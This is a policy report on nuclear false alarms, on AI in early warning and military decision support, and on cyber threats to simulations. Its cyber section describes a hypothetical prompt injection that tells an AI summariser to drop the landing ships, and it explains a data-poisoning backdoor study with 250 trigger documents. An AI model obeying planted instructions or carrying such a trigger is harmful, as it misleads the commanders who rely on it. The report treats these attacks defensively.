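Five weeks later, NORAD's display showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, had written for President Carter. A test scenario had got into the live warning display. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the display didn't match the data they received directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false in under six minutes.

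By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him. No nuclear forces went on higher alert.

A later National Security Archive publication is less reassuring. According to its headline, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". This is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. Brown wanted to reassure the president, and his six minutes may describe when officers at the Pentagon, rather than NORAD, made up their minds.

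The alarm occurred when NORAD was testing new software with a simulated world war and the simulated data crossed into the live system. The test was running on what the U.S. Space Force describes as an offline backup system, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how the data had crossed over. Newspapers wrongly reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but hadn't got one for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

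The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". In private, however, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, noted that such alerts weren't rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

The direct line from the sensors to the other command posts stopped this error. If SAC and the Pentagon had received only NORAD's processed picture, their screens would have matched NORAD's, and they would have had much less reason to doubt that picture.

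### June 1980: the faulty chip

According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, and the number soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After six minutes, its display showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by the northern radars. The Pentagon's display showed nothing until twelve minutes after the first alarm, when it showed 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly all landed.

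The command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts had different numbers. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because calling a threat assessment conference had already triggered its departure.

The cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. This message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip began randomly replacing zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so its officers couldn't see what their equipment was sending.

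On 6 June, NORAD tried to find the fault by setting up its computers as they had been three days earlier, and they produced another false warning of attack. A software fix installed after the first alarm didn't catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack, and added a display of outgoing warnings. In most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

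Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war. GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since starting a bomber's engines falls far short of sending it to attack. But the alarms came in fairly quiet weeks. In criticism summarised by the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that officers might have been more nervous in a crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment.

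The senators also asked whether the staff could have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of stray data. Brown shared this worry, and told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real warning.

### September 1983: Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite monitoring bunker outside Moscow, had orders to pass warnings up the chain of command. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard.

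Petrov reported a false alarm. He later said his main reason was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not five. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that he also distrusted the satellite system, and that the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. RFE/RL reported that sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the alarm, and that a program meant to filter out such signals had failed to reject it.

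Petrov's judgement stopped the error before the radars confirmed that he was right. An alert had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters, and other people would have had to believe it before anyone launched a missile, so the popular claim that Petrov alone saved the world goes too far. But if Petrov, as duty officer, had endorsed the alert, they would have had his endorsement in front of them and even less time than he had to judge it.

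*False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) treats this alarm and a Norwegian research rocket that Russian radars detected in January 1995 as the two most prominent cases on the Soviet and Russian side. Russia's second check may now be weak. Podvig's website, Russian strategic nuclear forces, reported in March 2025 that the country seemed to be down to three early-warning satellites, and in December that this part of the system was "not in good shape". If the satellites fail, the radars have to both give the first warning and check it, and about half the time has passed before they can do either.

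### RYAN and Able Archer

A warning can also build up over months from intelligence reports. In 1981 Soviet military intelligence and the KGB, the Soviet security service, began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad had to report signs that the West was preparing a first strike, such as lights burning late in government offices. Moscow also asked its London officers to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors aren't paid.

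Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, described a vicious circle. Moscow asked for alarming details, so officers sent them without believing them. Moscow then took the details as grounds for alarm and asked for more.

The KGB also had a computer model of the balance of forces. A 1990 review by the US president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it as using some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet experts considered 60% safe and 40% dangerously low, and by 1984 the figure was reportedly about 45%. The model's builders had to choose the weights without a war to test them against. A low score was also not evidence of American intentions, because either a weak Soviet economy or new American missiles could lower it.

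NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, so it looked much like what RYAN's officers were watching for. The Soviet air forces stopped most flying for about a week. According to Leonard Perroots, then the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, overhead photographs on 9 November showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on alert at a base in East Germany (quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*). Perroots advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response.

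Historians still disagree about how close this came to war. The 1990 review found that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", as reported in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Those who agree cite the armed aircraft, Gordievsky's account and the fear of surprise attack among Soviet leaders who remembered 1941.

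However, a 1984 US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles has argued that Soviet-bloc intelligence followed Able Archer well enough to know it was an exercise. Another historian, Mark Kramer, found no sign in the Politburo's records that Soviet leaders discussed it.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart mainly because an armed fighter on a runway fits both. A frightened leadership might have ordered it there, or a cautious local commander might have done so after seeing a large NATO exercise across the border. There is good evidence of unusual military precautions but little evidence that Moscow was about to attack. Perroots' decision against an alert still looks wise, because he didn't know which account was true, and a Western alert would have given Soviet officers a real sign of preparation to report.

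### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a sensor never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. (Nobody knows the first figure, and both are only for illustration.) If the sensor sounds an alarm, the probability that the attack is real is

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

A sensor that is right on 99.9% of days would still give mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. If 10 attacks occurred in a million days, there would also be about 1,000 false alarms, so only 10 of the 1,010 alarms would be real.

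| Evidence | Attacks in a million days that fit it | False alarms that fit it | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| A second report repeats the first sensor's data | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| A second sensor agrees but shares half the first one's false alarms | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| A second sensor that detects 99% of attacks shows nothing | 0.1 | 999 | 0.01% |

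In the second row, each sensor has the same false-alarm rate, and false alarms coincide only by chance. In the third row, the second report would have arrived whether or not the first was true, so it adds no evidence. The fourth row matters to designers because two sensors that share a power supply, a computer or a blind spot may provide little more evidence than one. The last row describes the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, when working sensors showed no attack.

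The result also depends on the political situation. In a crisis that raised the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, one alarm from the same sensor would mean an even chance that the attack was real. That makes independent checks more valuable in a crisis. Even if the probability of a real attack were 91%, a president who ordered retaliation would have about a one in eleven chance of starting the war.

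### When an exercise loses its label

AI makes it easy to turn one source into several reports. Suppose Blue's staff is rehearsing the defence of the island while real tension with Red is rising. In the script, Red's missiles hit an airstrip. One AI assistant summarises the event, a second puts the summary in a briefing, and a third finds the briefing in a database and recommends a response. If the first assistant leaves out the word "exercise", the duty officer sees three documents that agree. If the officer treated them as three independent sensors like those above, an attack would look more than 99.9% certain. But all three describe a scripted event, so they are not evidence of an attack.

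An article in Eurasia Review describes a similar chain of errors as a hypothetical risk for exercises such as NATO's STEADFAST DUEL 2026, which involved about 8,000 people from all 32 member countries. NATO didn't report any such failure during the exercise. The article recommends three precautions that a staff could adopt without waiting for better AI.

The first safeguard is a provenance mark that stays with the data. An invented strike might carry an event number, its author, the time and the word "exercise", and everything made from it would inherit the mark. Software could then count events instead of reports, so three briefings about event 417 would count as one event. A report with no mark should count as unverified, because otherwise an invented report that lost its mark would be treated as fact. Ordinary software should attach the marks, since a language model may drop them when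 it rewrites a paragraph.

Both simulated and real warnings need clear marks, because people in an exercise may also mistake a real emergency for part of the script. NORAD was running an exercise on 11 September 2001. When air traffic controllers phoned its north-east sector about a hijacked airliner, the person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?"

The second precaution is to give an AI assistant in an exercise a separate credential, such as a password or digital key, which proves that a program may use a system. The credential should work only on exercise systems and expire when the exercise ends. If the exercise needs real aircraft to move, the permission should list those movements and who approved them. Writing "exercise only" in the assistant's prompt is a much weaker precaution, because the live system will still accept an order the assistant sends by mistake.

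Finally, staff can test the boundary. They can strip the label from an invented report, replay an old briefing, or send a simulated order towards a live system, and record what the software blocks, what reaches a person and how long it takes to regain control. They also need to check whether later steps continue after the program that started them has stopped. The alarms of 9 November 1979 and 6 June 1980 both came from tests on or near live equipment, so the first tests should run on an isolated copy. During later ones, a duty officer at every receiving post needs to know that a test is under way.

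### AI in early warning

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how AI might help assess warnings of attack. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or recognise the unusual readings of a failing sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence.

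If better filtering cut false alarms in the example from 1 day in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance that a single alarm was real would rise from 1% to 9%. Officers would also hold fewer pointless conferences, which might keep them more alert. A program that recognised a faulty chip within seconds could save a commander several minutes.

But a filter can also reject a real attack that doesn't look like earlier launches. Developers can train it on missile tests and simulations, but they have no examples of a nuclear missile attack. An unfamiliar natural event can also cause a false alarm, as sunlight on clouds did with the Soviet program. Agahi adds that recognising a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

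Combining the data can also destroy the independence that makes two sensors useful. Suppose a program merges the satellite and radar data, and its own faults make it falsely report an attack confirmed by both sensors once in 10,000 days. In a million days, that adds 100 false alarms to the one expected by chance. If officers see only the program's conclusion, the probability that a "confirmed" attack is real falls from 91% to 9%. The officers of 1979 and 1980 found that something was wrong by checking the direct sensor feeds, so the program would be most useful if officers could see those feeds too.

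Opacity makes this worse. Petrov could reason that five missiles were too few for a real attack. If his screen had shown only "attack, 97%", he could have relied only on his general distrust of the system. In 1980, engineers suspected that one chip had caused the false alarms, but Brown had to tell Carter that they couldn't get it to fail again in tests. Tracing an error through a model with billions of internal numbers would probably be harder.

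AI may speed up warnings without giving leaders more time to decide. If both sides know that warnings arrive sooner, their planners may write faster responses into the war plans. A confident recommendation beside a countdown also puts pressure on a leader to act. AI is therefore easier to justify for detecting faults and sorting signals than for telling a president what an attack means.

### Keeping warning apart from launch

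Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who decide whether an attack is under way should not also be in charge of the response. They admitted that the question had received little or no formal study, but nobody they asked disagreed with the recommendation. It makes sense because an officer responsible for getting bombers away in time has a reason to believe an alarm early, while one who only assesses the alarm is freer to wait for more evidence.

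Odom went further in a 1979 memo, later published by the National Security Archive. He argued against launching land-based missiles on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that those missiles were under attack, and because the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Supporters of a fast launch feared that missiles still in the ground would not survive to retaliate. Submarines weaken that argument because they can retaliate later, even if an attack destroys every silo.

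In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to missiles if contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear explosions had occurred. It reportedly left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. Perimeter reduced the pressure on leaders to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. But the officers would have had little evidence besides the system's own when deciding whether to refuse.

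A safer arrangement allows quick protective steps that commanders can reverse, such as moving crews to their aircraft. It gives neither the warning software nor the advisory software any technical means to launch a weapon. Even reversible steps carry some risk, because the other side may see them and respond. When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a defence official could only express hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

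AI advice on strategy is better suited to the months before a crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay by Leo Keay that follows Payne's simulated nuclear crises, describes running structured scenarios hundreds of times with language models. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, well before their survival was at stake. Keay reports that tabletop exercises with people and his own political-military analysis led to similar conclusions, which he treats as corroboration. However, he had also given the model insights from war games, so the results may agree partly because they draw on the same source. He would leave nuclear decisions to people, as the United States and China agreed in 2024. That safeguard offers little protection if the people deciding can see only one program's conclusions.

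## Protecting simulations and decision support from cyber interference

The American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from stray test data and a faulty chip. An enemy who got into similar equipment could cause such errors on purpose and choose when they happened. War games, simulations and decision-support systems run on ordinary computers and networks, so they share most of the weaknesses of a bank's or hospital's computers. The results of simulations are also unusually hard to check, because the battle they describe hasn't happened.

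### Stealing, stopping and changing

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) uses the standard terms for three things that security protects and attackers may target. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information, availability means they can get it when they need it, and integrity means nobody has changed or deleted it without permission.

If Red stole Blue's simulation, it could learn not only Blue's plan but also what Blue assumes about Red's missiles, which plans Blue rejected, and when the chosen plan fails. If the files showed that the scattered airstrips are useless without fuel, Red would know to bomb the bridge on the only road. A South Korean lawmaker said that hackers took about 235 gigabytes of files from South Korea's military in 2016, including war plans drawn up with the United States. South Korea blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

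An attack that shuts down a system is easier to notice than one that alters its data. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Western governments blamed Russia. Users knew at once that the service had failed, so they could look for another one.

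Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, made Iranian uranium centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while sending normal readings to the control room. The Iranians could still tell from the broken centrifuges that something was wrong.

All three were real intrusions. There seems to be no public case of an enemy secretly changing a military simulation's results, so the risk is conjecture, though tests on related systems make it plausible.

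### A battle that never happens

If Red's hackers add false entries to the port records, Blue's decision-support system may forecast a landing within the week. Blue can discover the error when a patrol aircraft finds the docks empty or the week passes without a landing. A simulation used to choose ships for the 2030s can't be checked this way, because a war that would test its results may not happen for ten years, if at all.

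Strange results are also common when no one has tampered with a simulation. The Navy's STORM analysts found that a surprising result in a simulated campaign may come from chance, bad data or a typing error. An analyst who finds a wrong number will probably assume that a colleague mistyped it. If the change favours the weapon the sponsor already wants, the analyst may not look for an error at all.

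An intruder can reverse a simulation's result by changing one digit in its data. In the salvo example, all four defending ships are lost if each can stop one missile, and none is lost if each can stop three. Suppose the defenders are Blue's and trials support the lower figure. If an intruder changes the 1 to a 3 in the data file, the simulation will show Blue losing no ships instead of all four. The program will still run without an error message and draw the usual graphs.

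A provenance record would expose this change. It should name the trial that produced the interception figure, the date, and who entered and approved the figure. A second analyst should then recalculate the result from the trial report. If she copies the 3 from the data file instead, her arithmetic will be correct, but she will still conclude that Blue loses no ships.

A careful attacker would make a smaller change, such as raising the chance of stopping each missile from one-half to two-thirds in the version with random draws. Two-thirds is believable, but it makes heavy losses look much less likely.

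Analysts can't check every input of a large model. If a model has 3,000 inputs and an intruder has changed one, checking 100 at random gives only a 1 in 30 chance of finding it. Analysts do better if they first work out which inputs could reverse the result, perhaps 50 of them, and check all of those against the original documents. Random checks are still worth some effort because an attacker might slightly change many minor inputs at once.

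Analysts can also save a scenario with its random seed and exact result, and rerun it before each study. If the computer set-up is the same, a different result means somebody has changed the program or the data. This check takes little effort, but it can't detect a figure that was already false when the analysts saved the scenario. It also works poorly for language models, whose answers vary from run to run.

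### Points of entry

| Where an attacker may get in | Sign of trouble | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Source data, such as weapon trials or port records | A value differs from the original document, or changed without a named author | Signed files and a second source for the values that matter most |
| Training data | A model behaves oddly only when a certain name or phrase appears | Known suppliers, screening of the data, and tests that search for such triggers |
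| Supplied software | A program reads files or contacts computers that it has no need to | Code review, few permissions, and quick isolation |
| Documents that a language model reads | The answer follows an instruction found in a document | No power for the model to send or change anything without approval |
| Networks | Log-ins at odd hours, or unusually large transfers | Separate networks, encryption, and people who read the logs |
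| Displays | One screen disagrees with another that has its own link to the sensors | A direct feed that bypasses the main system |

Spies have already used suppliers' software to get into government networks. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds software update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, including US government agencies, though the intruders went on to exploit far fewer of them.

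A newer problem is that a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. In a hypothetical case, Red could plant a report containing a line that tells any AI summarising it to leave out the landing ships. Researchers demonstrated the general weakness in 2025 by showing that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

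### A hidden trigger in 250 documents

Data poisoning happens earlier, while developers are training a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of poisoned samples, even as the training set grows. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which for a large model would be an enormous amount.

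Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

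Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught a model to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. An armed force that fine-tunes a public model on its own examples should therefore care who wrote them, even if it has a large number.

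The result is a good reason to doubt ordinary safety tests, since a tester could ask a thousand questions without the trigger and find nothing wrong. But it falls well short of a working attack on a military adviser. Further training on clean text weakened one of the hidden behaviours, and Souly and colleagues say they didn't show any surviving the full training a commercial model receives. Gibberish is also easy to notice. A trigger that made a model's assessments of one ship slightly more optimistic would be far more useful to an enemy, but the researchers didn't test anything so subtle.

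### What testers found in American weapons

From 2012 to 2017, Pentagon testers found that nearly every weapon system they tested during development had weaknesses that could make a mission fail. They mostly used simple tools. GAO reports that one team of two got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, although a test official objected that such times mean little when a determined enemy could spend years trying.

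One test team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system. Several teams could copy, change or delete data. In some tests nobody noticed the intruders, even when they were deliberately "noisy". One team stayed hidden for several weeks. When another restarted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. In another case the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators ignored it because it was always red.

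Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers received more information than an enemy would have. The testers replied that enemies have more time and money. Most tests lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers have the better argument, since they rarely needed advanced methods. Still, GAO was describing weapons in development, whose builders had time to fix the flaws before anyone used them, though they did not always do so. In one case they had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

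GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that programmes were doing more cyber testing, but that contracts often did not require security. According to Defense Daily, three of the five programmes reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded the contract.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed key cyber assessments before the decisions those assessments should inform. Only four of the 19 programmes on a faster route to production had done the recommended assessments in time or planned to. The Air Force intends to run two key cyber tests on the B-52 bomber's new radar after production starts, when flaws are harder to fix. Most programmes also lacked a strategy for "zero trust", which means verifying every user and piece of software, even inside the network.

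The Pentagon's central testing office has shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records that its cyber assessment programme fell from ten posts to five in mid-2025 and had recovered to nine by January 2026. The office's oversight list dropped from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. The Pentagon therefore has fewer ways to find out whether American weapons are more secure than in 2018, though they may well be.

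### The Army's NGC2 prototype

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) brings data from sensors, vehicles and soldiers into one picture for commanders. The defence company Anduril built the prototype with Palantir and other firms. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo that identified "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

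Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported that a memo advised the Army to treat the system's prototype as "very high risk". Reuters' *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* reported that any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no log of what users did, and the Army hadn't assessed the applications from outside companies. The memo was an internal review, and it warned about what an enemy could do. The missing log would have been especially serious for data integrity, because nobody could have established who had changed a figure or when.

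The Army said it had already mitigated several of the risks. Its chief information officer told Stone that the Army had fixed many problems within days or weeks and was still working on one application. Anduril said the memo described an outdated version. A critic quoted in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) argued that such concerns belong in a discussion rather than a memo. A discussion is quicker, but a written list lets later reviewers check whether each problem has been fixed. In December, Congress was considering withholding half of NGC2's funding until it had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025).

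By the summer of 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that each now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring software detected odd behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked for tampering. These safeguards are a real improvement on the prototype, but a report from outside testers would be more convincing than the current evidence, which comes from the Army. The Army has declared NGC2 ready to expand, and its leaders see moving too slowly as the bigger risk, according to U.S. Army's *Army leaders*.

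### Attackers with AI

Skilled hackers are scarce and can take months to break into a well-defended network, but AI can now do part of that work. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI systems' ability to carry out cyber tasks on their own was growing faster than the earlier trend.

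The institute's results come from tests, so they don't show how often AI could break into a defended military network. However, AI agents in some cyber tests that year reached real organisations.

Defenders can also use AI to search their own code, but they may not be able to act on the findings as fast as attackers can. Officials from one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months. Skipping the tests would risk discovering a faulty update in flight. If AI shortens the time an attacker needs to find and use a flaw, that delay becomes more dangerous even if defenders work as fast as before.

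### Misreading an intrusion

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been advising them.

Real espionage is harder to judge, because an intruder who only wants to read Blue's warning data needs much the same access as one who means to switch the warning system off, and both begin by exploring the network. If Blue finds Red's code there during the island crisis, it can work out what the code is able to do but not what Red intends. If Blue assumes the worst, it might scatter its fighters, and Red might take that for preparation to attack. Red's leaders may not know about the intrusion if their intelligence service began it years earlier. The date of the intrusion is therefore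 useful evidence. Access gained three years ago is weak evidence of an attack planned for this week, but Blue can establish the date only if somebody kept the logs.

Suspicion of tampering can also make officers doubt accurate warnings. With the illustrative figures used earlier for missile attacks, an alarm from two independent sensors meant a 91% chance that the attack was real. Suppose Blue now discovers an intruder in the warning network, and its officers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance on any day that the intruder will fake an attack on both sensors. A million days would then contain about 1,000 faked alarms and 10 real attacks, so the same double alarm would mean only about a 1% chance of a real attack. Red could therefore weaken Blue's warning system without faking anything, just by letting Blue find the break-in. Blue's officers might then have good reason to doubt the alarm during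 a real attack.

Blue could restore some confidence with a sensor link that doesn't pass through the suspect network. It could also shut the network down and clean it, but that would leave Blue with less warning during a crisis.

### What the defences cost

A digital signature is a code that a program computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even a single digit in the file has changed. A signature would catch the altered interception figure if the intruder changed it after an official had signed the file, but not if the official signed a false figure in good faith. The corrupted SolarWinds update, for example, carried the company's own valid signature. Signing also takes staff time, because every honest correction needs a new signature and somebody has to guard the keys. That time is easily worth spending on inputs that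 can reverse a result.

Separating a simulation from other networks keeps out many attackers, but data and security fixes then arrive late, often on a portable drive that may carry malicious code. Radio and radar receivers also let signals in, as GAO pointed out after some officials said their weapons were safer because they had no direct internet connection. Separation suits a planning model that needs new data once a month far better than it suits a system like NGC2, which is useful only when connected.

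Red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission, give better evidence of its security than a list of installed safeguards. They need scarce specialists and can disrupt the system they test. One test GAO reviewed had to stop for safety reasons after a simple scan. For a simulation, a red team could secretly change one important input and see whether the analysts find it before they brief the result. A trusted official would need to keep a record of the change and make sure it never reached a real decision. The exercise wastes money unless someone then fixes the weaknesses it finds.

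Fallback procedures let people keep working when they lose a system or stop trusting it. At the Army's 2026 test of NGC2, some soldiers lost access to parts of it because of poor connections, and some kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. Whiteboards are slow and can't show hundreds of vehicles moving, and practicing with them takes training time away from the new system, but hackers can't alter them remotely. An analyst's fallback may be as simple as working the salvo equation by hand.

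Recovery takes practice too. In one of GAO's cases, the operators needed outside help to restore a system after the testers had compromised it. Restoring the latest backup may not help, because it may already contain data the intruder altered. The hackers who stole personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management had been in its networks for at least 14 months before they were discovered in 2015. If a simulation office kept its backups for a year, an intruder who stayed that long could have tampered with the data in all of them. A useful drill is to rebuild the model on a clean computer from the original trial reports and try to reproduce the last published result. This might take several analysts a week or more, and they would probably find some honest mistakes as well.

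## Deciding how much authority automated analysis should have

After testing its model and protecting its data, a staff still has to decide which actions the model's output can trigger. Public debate has focused on weapons that fire by themselves, but much of the software in real headquarters, and in this report's island example, only gives advice. The rules for such software are less developed.

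### Five levels of authority

Blue could have given its decision-support system any of five levels of authority.

| Level | What the software does in the island example | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | Shows which ships are loading in Red's ports | Nothing |
| Forecast | Estimates a 70% chance of a landing within the week | Nothing |
| Recommend | Ranks scattering the fighters above keeping them in shelters | The fighters stay |
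| Act unless stopped | Announces that it will send the order in ten minutes | The fighters scatter |
| Act alone | Sends the order and reports it afterwards | The fighters scatter |

The same equipment can operate at more than one level of authority. According to SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous*, the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships, has automatic modes and modes that indicate targets but need a person's authorisation to fire.

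The lower levels of authority have more influence than their names suggest. A map that shows a dozen loaded ships but omits the empty barracks behind them will push a commander towards scattering the fighters before anyone has recommended it. If reviewers approve every recommendation within 20 seconds, the software is close to acting alone, regardless of its official level of authority.

Changing software's authority from "recommend" to "act unless stopped" means that actions nobody has time to review go ahead instead of being dropped. Suppose software proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers have time to look at 600. They catch 80% of the errors they see and never reject a good proposal. If every action needs approval, Blue carries out 540 good actions and 12 wrong ones, and the other 360 good ones never happen. If actions go ahead unless somebody objects, Blue carries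 out all 900 good ones and 52 wrong ones. Gaining 360 good actions at the risk of 40 more mistakes is well worth it for deliveries of spare parts, but it could be a disaster for air strikes.

### Supplies, targets and nuclear weapons

| | Supply planning | Target selection | Nuclear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people reverse a mistake? | Usually, by turning the truck around | Not after the weapon hits | No |
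| How much time do they have? | Hours to weeks | About a minute against a missile, often days for a building | Minutes |
| Can they check the output? | Yes, by counting stocks and deliveries | Partly, if they have separate intelligence | Only by comparing independent sensors |
| Highest level that seems reasonable | Act alone, within set limits | Recommend, or act unless stopped against incoming missiles | Describe |

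A rough calculation helps with the easier cases. Let *m* be the software's error rate when it acts alone, *h* the error rate when people review its output, *C* the cost of an error and *D* the cost of waiting for the review. Letting the software act alone does better on average when

(*m* − *h*)*C* < *D*

Suppose the software sends 5% of trucks to the wrong place, and reviewers cut that to 3%. A wrong trip wastes 10 hours, and waiting for review delays every truck by half an hour. Review saves an average of 0.2 hours per truck but adds 0.5, so Blue should let the software send the trucks. But if a truck carries the only fuel for the airstrips, a wrong trip might be as bad as 100 hours' delay. Review then saves an average of 2 hours per truck, well above the half hour it adds. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a sensible limit on its authority would depend on the cargo.

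The calculation fails for nuclear response because nobody can measure *m* without real attacks to test against, and *C* includes starting a nuclear war. For targeting, testers can estimate the error rates from trials, but people disagree about how to weigh a civilian's life against a delay, or whether to weigh the two at all.

### The case for relying on it more

Speed is a much better argument for giving software authority in missile defence than in most staff work. A ship's crew may have little more than a minute to respond after a low-flying missile comes over the horizon, but most staff work has no such deadline. If software drafts a plan in ten minutes instead of two days, the staff can spend three hours checking it and still finish sooner. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also argued from speed on 30 September 2026, when he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to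 support it," as quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He was talking mainly about how slowly the Pentagon buys equipment, and it can buy drones faster without letting them choose their own targets.

Another argument for automated analysis is that people can't review everything their sensors collect. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in 2017 because analysts couldn't keep up with the video from drones. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

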